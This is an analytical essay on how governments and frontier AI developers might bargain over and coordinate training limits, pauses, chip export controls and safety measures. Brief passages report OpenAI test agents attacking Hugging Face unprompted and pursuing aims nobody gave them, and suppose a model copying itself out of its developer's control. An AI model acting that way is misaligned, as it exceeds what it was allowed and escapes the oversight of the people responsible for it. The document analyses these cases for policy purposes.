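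| Condition for raising or ending the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| States create a joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society's defences improve enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

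A fixed expiry date is easy to check but has nothing to do with safety, and developers who expect the limit to end can spend the last year preparing to exceed it. A period without incidents is weak evidence that ending the limit is safe, since it shows how models behave under the limit rather than beyond it. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an incident deliberately.

Improved preparedness is closest to what the parties care about, but they would have to define it. They could ask a council of experts to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, though governments might reject the answer. They could instead require a capable model to resist every attempt to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours attacking a system, and no single person broke through on all ten test cases. In a later public challenge, several people did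 so within five days.

Finke recommends postponing the choice because nobody can yet write a satisfactory condition. The limit would apply for five years, during which a new organization would propose relaxation conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it.

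The four-month period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a country outside the treaty started building one, members could leave in time to stay ahead. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. That treaty allowed no early exit, but Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended two years later, on the earliest date its terms allowed.

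### Finke's proposal and the four cases

Finke's proposal reverses the default after five years. While the limit is in force, large training runs require everyone's agreement but S continues without it, as when only K expires, so C can hold out for good relaxation conditions. In the fifth year, extending the limit requires everyone's agreement, as when only S expires, so A can reject whatever the new organization proposes, refuse the extension and start training without restrictions.

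A is more tempted to wait as the expiry date approaches. Suppose A could accept a lasting package of K and S now, worth two points a year, or wait, losing two points a year under S alone until the limit expires and then gaining four a year from K alone. With *m* years left, A prefers to wait if 6*d*ᵐ ≥ 4. With five years left, that requires a *d* of at least about 0.92, so A might well settle early. With one year left, 0.67 is enough. The parties would do better to agree on the conditions soon after the limit takes effect. But Finke's timetable lets them delay the decision until the end, when they should know more but A has less reason to compromise.

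This result depends on A wanting the limit to end. Finke assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If the race after expiry left A with one point a year instead of four, A would prefer the package, and all three members would want to renew. His proposal should therefore work well among governments that still share that fear after five years. But he expects some to worry less than others, and under consensus the least worried could decide the outcome. He suggests letting a chosen group of signatories approve the next phase, which would stop small states from holding it up. The United States and China would presumably both be in that group, so either could still refuse.

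Another design, modeled on the krill cap, would keep the original limit until the parties agree to change it and let only the increases expire. A failed renewal would then return everyone to the original limit instead of leaving them with none. As when only K expires, C could block training runs that would benefit the group, or keep demanding more in return for allowing them. Governments might also refuse to sign a limit with no end date, which is why Finke gives sovereignty so much weight. His withdrawal clause would help, but it would also let a state that no longer wanted the limit leave within four months if it could present its reasons as extraordinary events.

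## Does linkage keep safety measures from being traded away?

If A and B can have their training runs only by accepting the safety reduction, C might seem to have secured the reduction as well as won it. This protective argument for linkage has four premises:

1. Some members want the capability.
2. They can't get it without the safety measure.
3. The members who want safety will refuse the capability until they get the measure.
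4. Nobody can separate the two afterwards.

If all four premises hold, the members adopt the safety measure and keep it for as long as they want the capability. In practice, each tends to be only partly true, and linkage then protects only part of the measure.

### Where the argument can fail

Linkage protects the safety measure only if the members who dislike it also want the capability, because otherwise C's consent has no value to them. If B had no use for large training runs, it would lose one point from the package and object, however much A wanted K. A could still cover B's loss with a side payment from its own two-point gain, though that would add another bargain to the deal.

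The claim that A and B can't get K without S is more often wrong. Frontier developers don't generally need anyone's permission to train a model, and a member that does may find a way around the requirement. Suppose A and B could carry out half the training runs without the body's consent. Refusing the package would then be worth two points to A, as much as K and S together, so A would no longer gain by accepting the full reduction. If they could carry out four-fifths of the runs, refusing would be worth 3.2 points to A, and it would accept at most 40% of the reduction. C would lose 1.6 points from those runs even without a deal, so it would settle for as little as 8%. C's best response is to make evasion harder before bargaining.

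C will refuse K alone, but it may well accept K with a weak version of S. A and B can also press C on other issues, as A did earlier by threatening to stop sharing security research. C can resist by limiting its own authority to compromise. For example, a government whose parliament has ruled out anything less than the full reduction can truthfully say that it has no authority to accept less. But if C misjudges what A will accept, everyone loses the package.

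Finally, A may take K and let S decay. The best remedy is a clause that ends the permission when the reduction ends, but it does little once A has its model or hardware.

### How much of the measure survives

Suppose that the members can adopt any share *s* of the safety reduction, from 0 to 1, and that its costs and benefits are proportional to *s*. The package is then worth 4 − 2*s* to A, 3 − *s* to B and 5*s* − 2 to C. C accepts if 5*s* − 2 ≥ 0, so *s* must be at least 0.4.

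| Share of S adopted | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +3.2 | +2.6 | 0 | +5.8 |
| 70% | +2.6 | +2.3 | +1.5 | +6.4 |
| 100% | +2 | +2 | +3 | +7 |

If A can make a final offer that the others must accept or reject, it will propose the safety measure at 40% strength. C is no worse off than with no deal, so it doesn't object. Linkage keeps the measure from disappearing, but A can still dilute it until C is indifferent between the deal and no deal.

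If C could make the final offer, it would ask for all of S and something extra, because A and B would each still have two points to give up. When nobody controls the last offer, economists often predict the result with the Nash bargaining solution, which is the deal with the largest product of the members' gains. Here, that deal is the full reduction, with a product of 12 (2 × 2 × 3), compared with about 9 for a 70% reduction and zero for a 40% one. So dilution isn't inevitable, but C should worry about who drafts the final text.

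The 40% figure also assumes that C values every part of the reduction equally. If the first few inspectors provide most of the benefit, C might value a share *s* at 5√*s* instead of 5*s*, and would accept as little as 16% of the measure. But if a safety test is useless unless developers complete all of it, C will insist on the whole test. C therefore does better to ask for measures that are hard to divide. A cap on computing power, by contrast, is easy to dilute because negotiators can raise the number.

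So far C has counted only its own gains and losses. Suppose people outside the body, who are almost everyone when the members are companies, would lose four points from K and gain five from the whole of S. If C weighed their interests equally with its own, it would require 10*s* − 6 ≥ 0, or at least 60% of the reduction. If C ignores them, A can push the share down to 40%, and a deal that no member opposed leaves the outsiders two points worse off.

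Something like this has happened in real packages. The warheads that NATO offered to withdraw in 1979 were outmoded. In the climate talks, linkage helped least with emission cuts, although governments had plenty of other reasons to resist deep cuts.

### Keeping safety out of the bargain

Members could instead decide safety questions separately from other issues and offer nothing in return. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) rejects any package deal between Washington and Beijing and argues that their safety talks should be insulated from their economic contest, because "existential risks can't become bargaining chips". Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which he drafted with an AI model, would likewise limit a permanent dialogue to dangers that neither country can fully guard against alone, and leave their wider technological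 competition unresolved.

Separation works well for measures that every member wants, such as the accident reports that A, B and C share. B could demand a concession for agreeing to the reports only because A and C had something else to give it. If the reports are decided on their own, A and C have nothing to offer, and B would only lose the reports by objecting. A dispute over training runs also can't hold up the reports, the way the dispute over a protected area held up the krill rule.

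Separation can also protect a measure that is already in force. Suppose S has no expiry date and the members can repeal it only by consensus. A and B would gain three points between them by ending it, while C would lose five, so A and B couldn't compensate C and still come out ahead. But if C sends its trade minister, who values S at only two points, A and B could offer to buy two and a half points' worth of C's farm exports. The minister would accept, and C would end up two and a half points worse off. This can't happen if the trade minister has no authority over S.

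But if the members had not yet adopted S, separation would leave it without support, and A and B would object as they did at the start. A cap on training or a duty to wait before using a new model burdens some parties, and they need a reason to accept it.

How much support a safety measure needs depends on how much a country gives up by adopting it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow its own AI development at less risk to its lead than many people think. The article estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. If American companies held back new models, Chinese companies would have less to copy. The article concludes that the United States may be able to regulate without an agreement with China, in which case an American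 safety measure would need little or no concession from Beijing. However, the estimates of how much China gains by following are uncertain.

Separation also fails if one side ignores it. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. American officials had wanted the talks to continue despite other disagreements, but had no way to make China continue them.

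### A minimum that nobody can trade

Members can combine the two approaches by setting a minimum and bargaining only above it. If A, B and C ruled out any package with less than 80% of S, A's best final offer would give A 2.4 points, B 2.2 and C 2, instead of leaving C with nothing.

A would do worse under the rule than without it, so it might resist. A is more likely to agree before anyone knows who will draft the final text, especially if the rule also limits what C can add. C can set a minimum without A's help by passing a domestic law that forbids its negotiators to accept less.

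A minimum can also prevent useful small deals. Suppose the members consider only a quarter of the training runs, which would be worth one point to A. A would accept at most half of S in return. With half of S, the three members would gain 2.25 points in total, but an 80% minimum would rule the deal out.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed minimum rules for AI in American law on 30 November 2026. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he asked Congress for five rules, including compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a highly capable model to improve later ones. States could set stricter rules, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they complied. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the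 Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents the five rules as the least that effective legislation should contain. Congress would still have to agree on this minimum, so opponents could weaken it during negotiations.

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests a minimum for trade in AI chips. The United States would sell chips to China but keep a fixed advantage in computing power by tying the quality of the chips it exports to the quality of those China makes. As Chinese chips improved, American companies could sell better ones. A minimum that covered only quality would be easy to undercut by buying more chips. The article warns that quantity matters too, since Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million of the Nvidia chips that Washington had agreed to license.

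### What Washington and Beijing exchanged

American export controls are a test of both approaches. Since 2022 the United States has barred companies from selling most advanced AI chips to China. Access to those chips resembles K for China, and Washington could in principle ask for a safety commitment in return.

In practice, the two governments have mostly traded chip controls against minerals and tariffs. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, in retaliation for wider chip controls. The following April, the Trump administration halted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the American limits. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that the administration reversed the decision three months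 later. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the reversal was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets.

| When | American move | Chinese move | Evidence of an exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Allows H20 sales again | Eases exports of rare earth magnets | Lutnick said so |
| November 2025 | Cuts tariffs and suspends a rule extending export controls to blacklisted firms' subsidiaries | Suspends its minerals ban and newer rare earth controls | Both governments presented the moves as parts of one truce |
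| December 2025 | Approves sales of Nvidia's stronger H200 | None announced | None |
| September 2026 | Agrees to an AI incident channel and work on tariff cuts | Agrees to the same and to buy American coal | Announced together, with no stated exchange |
| November 2026 | Restricts China's use of American chips in foreign data centres | Threatens countermeasures, then extends its pause on the minerals ban | Beijing said the restrictions broke an understanding |

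The H200 approval looks least like a bargain. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that Trump didn't seem to have received anything from China for it, and that he had won the truce six weeks earlier without offering chips. The United States did charge a 25% tariff on H200s bound for China, according to Tech Trenches' blog post *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*. But the buyers paid the tariff, and the Chinese government promised nothing.

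Reporting on the September summit, Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) mentioned the AI channel alongside a pledge to keep working on tariff cuts covering $30 billion of goods and Chinese purchases of at least 10 million tonnes of coal. Zhang's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) noted that the two countries' trade negotiators had discussed AI days before the summit, during their economic talks in New York. Discussing both subjects in the same talks isn't evidence that the negotiators traded one for the other.

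The November 2026 restrictions dealt with rented chips. After the Trump administration shelved a Biden-era rule in May 2025, Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia's chips in other countries, as Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* explains. Estimates of rented chips' share of China's AI computing power range from about a fifth to two-fifths. Under the new rule, a foreign data centre needs an American licence to give Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Existing providers have ninety days to comply. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* points out that the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so Chinese companies could still rent chips in Virginia.

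The Commerce Department announced this rule three days before Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. Chips didn't come up in Trump's opening remarks or in China's account of the meeting, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The article also repeats American media reports that Trump had put off even tougher limits, and quotes him as saying, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there". He may have postponed the limits in return for a friendly summit, but nobody has documented such a deal.

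On 24 November China extended its pause on the minerals ban. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* found no evidence connecting the extension with Trump's successful lobbying for Nvidia to bring back its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who favours selling chips to China. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping the AI dispute from affecting the truce while retaining the option to escalate. So China was keeping the issues separate for the time being, but could still threaten escalation to link them later.

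### Who wanted to trade chips for safety

According to Tech Trenches' summary of press reports, before the September summit the United States hoped China would help against AI-directed cyberattacks and that companies in both countries would share information about threats, while China wanted the United States to loosen export controls. Nobody has published evidence that either government proposed trading one for the other.

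The American advocates of linkage mostly preferred threats to offers. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argued that China won't accept a pacing agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thought stronger export controls would improve the American negotiating position if Washington ever wanted an AI treaty. He proposed closing the routes by which China can get K without S, so that a later concession would be worth more.

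In *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, Miller mentions analysts who thought the United States might gain influence if China came to depend on rented chips. The United States can cut off access to a rented chip but can't easily recover one it has sold, so renting comes closest to providing a capability that China would lose if the safety measure ended. However, a Chinese company could train its model before the United States cut off access, and would keep the model afterwards.

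Others opposed offering chips at all. Chhabra (2025), who works for Anthropic, told the Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for slower growth in AI capability so that protection against its risks could keep up. It also urged Washington not to sell powerful chips to China, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* favoured talking to Beijing while maintaining maximum pressure, and doubted that China would honour robust safety commitments. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said nobody could verify such a commitment, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*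 (2026). If he's right, China could accept the chips and quietly neglect S.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* explains why people who want to slow AI down may also want the strictest controls. They argue that if frontier AI is dangerous enough that its development should be slowed, the United States can accept a slowdown only if China slows down too. Rhodium estimates that if Washington let Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers, the United States would have three to five times as much computing power as China by 2030. Strict enforcement would give it five to seventeen times as much, depending mainly on how many chips China could make itself. How much China would concede for access therefore depends on its own chip production, and could fall while diplomats are still negotiating.

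China may already want the chips less than the protective argument requires. The House Foreign Affairs Committee revealed that Washington had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. But in September, Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the licensed chips still weren't moving. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, later spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. China has been steering its companies towards domestic chips. It might have wanted the newer Blackwell chips more, but Trump was talking of waiting two or three years to sell those.

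It's also hard to find a government that valued a joint slowdown enough to play C's part. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, writes that Chinese policymakers think AI is still far from rapidly improving itself, and asks why they would accept a slowdown. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump at the Shenzhen summit opposing "anything to control or stifle" the technology. An American negotiator acting on that view would have traded chips for soybeans before asking for a limit on training. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan called a grand bargain on AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

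### Whether anyone traded a safety measure

No public record shows either government giving up a cap, test or inspection of AI systems in exchange for chips, minerals or tariffs, but the two had adopted no joint measure of that kind to trade away. The two leaders agreed to set up the incident channel, and Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions involving AI. They reached that understanding in the same week that Washington tightened its chip controls, which suggests that modest safety measures can survive a dispute over technology without either side making concessions for them. Keeping safety separate from the dispute seems to have worked for promises that required very little of either government. But the understanding on military decisions appeared in no written statement, and neither government has explained how it would check compliance.

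The answer changes if export controls count as safety measures. People who think pacing is possible only while China lacks computing power would say the United States traded part of a safety measure for magnets in the summer of 2025. Huang and others who think tighter controls merely push China towards self-reliance would say that what it traded was not a safety measure. The controls limit a dangerous capability, but they do not require American developers to be more careful, and successive administrations have justified them mainly on grounds of military and economic advantage. It is probably better to treat them as leverage that could support a safety measure. On that reading, Washington traded some of its leverage for other things in 2025 and gave up more that December without getting a concession from China.

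The conditions on the H200 sales are the most likely case of dilution. The Trump administration had promised robust conditions to calm critics. Early in 2026 the Commerce Department sent its draft to Nvidia, which asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps two other Chinese companies for comments, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). The Chinese companies suggested edits, and an Nvidia lawyer explained their position to American agencies on a call. The department says the final conditions were lengthy and robust and protected national security. It isn't clear whether the department accepted any of the edits, and only comparing the draft with the final licences would show whether the buyers weakened the conditions.

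## How frontier developers have tried to coordinate

Frontier developers could slow down without waiting for the US and Chinese governments, but they have no council in which to decide this together. The closest is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. That September, *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) urged the founders to let the Forum oversee their safety tests and to require its members to promise to pause. The Forum evidently lacked these powers then, and there is no public sign that it has gained either since. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but they aren't obliged to act on the warnings they receive.

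Developers have mostly made parallel pledges. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. They endorsed one text, but each company chooses its own levels and judges for itself whether it has reached them. If two of them stop at the same point, they are acting in parallel rather than because they agreed to stop together.

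At least 1,200 employees signed the July 2026 statement on the danger of slowing down alone, but they couldn't commit their employers to anything. Their signatures suggest that a joint slowdown would have supporters inside the companies, much as the Bonn package of 1978 had supporters inside each government.

### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett worked out how developers might stop together. Several later proposals resemble their scheme, which has five steps:

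1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and deploying similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and holds back related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
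4. The developer contains the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold, which might be more demanding than the test that triggered the pause.

Under the pausing scheme that Alaga and Schuett describe, developers would not vote on whether to start a pause. Each would have consented in advance, so a developer that wanted to carry on could not block the pause by objecting, as it could in a consensus body. The scheme has four versions, which differ mainly in who has authority over the developers.

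| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers can apply pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor |
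| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

The designs are most likely to fail at the decision to end a pause, shown in the last column. If each developer decides for itself, those whose models passed the test will want to resume first. If the developers decide together by consensus, one that has fallen behind can refuse to end the pause until it has caught up. An auditor avoids both problems, but companies might not trust one organization with a decision that could cost them billions of dollars. Alaga and Schuett still thought a mutual auditor was the most promising version for the near term, and wanted a legal requirement eventually.

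They also acknowledged other weaknesses. A company can break a contract and pay the penalty. A leading developer might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its rivals. Developers might also keep improving their methods on small models during a pause, then advance suddenly when it ended. The case for the scheme was theoretical because nobody had tried it. However, in a survey of 51 experts, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

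In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. That September, Amodei wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. His proposal is close to the third step of coordinated pausing, but no agreement obliged developers to follow it. The incident might not have triggered coordinated pausing anyway. Alaga and Schuett designed the scheme around tests of what a model can do, whereas Amodei was also alarmed that the agents had pursued aims nobody gave them.

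### Planning for someone else's emergency

Company safety policies deal mainly with what a developer will do about its own models. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that they focus on preventing disasters and neglect how companies would respond together if prevention failed. Suppose a model copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself. Other developers might need to withdraw similar models, and cloud companies might need to cut off computing power. None of the policies Mengesha examined has an explicit trigger for such a case, so the companies would first discuss it during the crisis.

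Mengesha thinks companies underinvest in joint plans because everyone shares the benefits, while the burden falls on whoever slows down or keeps staff and equipment in reserve. Publishing a plan also gives away some bargaining power with regulators and competitors. Uncertainty makes the underinvestment worse. In experiments modelled on climate change, groups had to contribute enough to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. When they didn't know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even among people who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate.

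The proposed remedy is a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and for plans that depended on one another. Companies might also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their triggers were met, much like the deposits A and B could have made with a third party.

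The registry wouldn't need consensus, because each company would write its own plan. But this also means every company could promise to wait for the others, though developers would at least discover that problem before an emergency. Mengesha reasonably argues that such a scheme could improve on uncoordinated responses even though it wouldn't guarantee compliance.

### Promises that depend on rivals

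OpenAI made an early conditional commitment in its 2018 charter. It promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would itself judge both the odds and the project's values, so it could always conclude that the condition hadn't been met.

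Some of Anthropic's conditions instead release it from a safety measure. Mengesha points to a provision that lets Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without those safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

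There is a reasonable case for the change, because a careful company that stops while careless ones carry on may lose its influence over how the technology develops without making anyone safer. But Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months isn't a significant lead, and every developer adopted Anthropic's condition, none would have to pause. The promise would apply only when competition was weak, which is when a company needs it least.

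In June 2026 Anthropic said it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did, which is weaker than a promise. If two developers each promised to slow down if the other did, both could slow down, but both could also continue at full speed without breaking their promises. To slow down together, one has to move first or both have to agree on a starting date, and each needs a way to check the other's training runs. Expecting to deal with each other for years would help, but only if they could detect cheating quickly.

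### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September essay, Amodei tried to solve the problem of checking compliance first. He asked each frontier developer to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.

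Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress, with government support where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei said these steps could happen in a different order. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted companies to begin setting voluntary standards while legislators worked on a law, and thought this would work better if evaluators were already in place.

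In 2023 he did not think a pause was worthwhile, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety research.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support. Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators. OpenAI had followed another company's move within days, as Gorbachev followed Bush's in 1991. But evaluators alone don't make a company train models more slowly, so OpenAI's promise is little evidence of whether it would match a more demanding step.

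In October Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The next month METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Rivals could learn from such a finding. However, Mowshowitz thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access they promised, because even well-intentioned companies have trade secrets to protect.

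### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its terms. Each company promises to

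- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they don't break into other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that those controls work;
- have an independent auditor or evaluator check them too;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure that somebody fixes any problems.

The accord comes closer to a joint decision than the Seoul pledges, because the signatories also promised to meet and "establish standards and best practices". Those meetings could become the forum that developers lack. But the terms don't set out how the companies would adopt a standard or what would happen if one refused. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass different checks. Neither Microsoft nor any Chinese developer signed.

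The four promises don't limit how capable a model can be or how soon a company can train the next one, so a company could keep all of them and still race. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

On 30 November Anthropic adopted a rule that it must wait 14 days before using a new model that advances the frontier to improve the capabilities of future models. It can use the model for safety research immediately. Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from accelerating out of control. According to Freedom Bunker, he wanted Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

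How much this slows a developer depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose building a successor takes *T* days with existing models and *t* days with the new one. If researchers carry on with the existing models during a wait of *w* days, the successor arrives

*w*(1 − *t*/*T*)

days later than it would have done without the wait. If the new model cuts the work from 180 days to 90, a 14-day wait delays the successor by only seven days. A 60-day wait delays it by 30 days, and a 90-day wait by 45.

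The effect is much greater if the new model can do nearly everything itself. If it could build a successor in 10 days, a 14-day wait would extend that to about 23 days, and a 60-day wait would extend it to about 67. These numbers are invented, but they show why the rule is a sensible way to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. The rule slows development only a little while people still do most of the work, and slows it more as they do less.

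The rule would need careful definitions. A company might use an unfinished version of a model and argue that the waiting period had not begun. It might also label research as safety work, and as Alaga and Schuett pointed out, some safety techniques also make models more capable. The rule also guarantees only that there is time to study a model. When the wait ends, the company can use the model even if the study is unfinished, unless someone has the power to extend the wait.

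Amodei's other proposals for Congress partly deal with this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, the speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks before training or internally deploying advanced models, and government could block models it judged unsafe. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. Under these rules, a company whose model hadn't passed would have to stop, even after 90 days.

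Anthropic also delayed its next pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training, to work on security first. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, and Anthropic said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. According to The Straits Times, delaying pretraining let Anthropic move staff to security work, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. This is some evidence that developers can use extra time productively, although the figure comes from Anthropic and doesn't show how serious the problems were.

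### OpenAI's capability thresholds

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

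OpenAI suggested measuring capability by combining perplexity with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for using it in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. He reported log-perplexity, for which lower scores are better. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began solving open problems in mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model.

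Pachocki expected other major new abilities to appear at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, but didn't know what they would be. He wanted developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they had achieved a specific advance in monitoring, such as a successor to the current method of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

Training a model to reason step by step can make it far more capable without improving its perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledged. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on perplexity and still build a much more dangerous model. Scores are also hard to compare between companies because each company tests on different data. OpenAI's published scores come from predicting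 its own internal code, which outsiders can't check, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also thinks the companies' scores can't be directly compared.

Even so, the company gave its competitors useful information by publishing the scores, and developers need a common measure to set a common limit. Amodei welcomed the publication as a step in that direction. Altman suggested that the companies could discuss perplexity when they met to set standards under the White House accord.

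Agreeing on the first limit would be hard. A limit just beyond the best existing model would stop the leading developer almost immediately, while its rivals could keep improving until they reached it, so the leader would prefer a more distant limit than its rivals would. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as calling the plan "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki hadn't specified the monitoring milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. The later post by Altman and Brockman didn't settle those questions.

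### When developers disagree

If developers can't agree on a limit, the default is that they all keep training. The table compares how each arrangement would handle a disagreement about whether it was safe to go ahead.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What triggers action | What ends it | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
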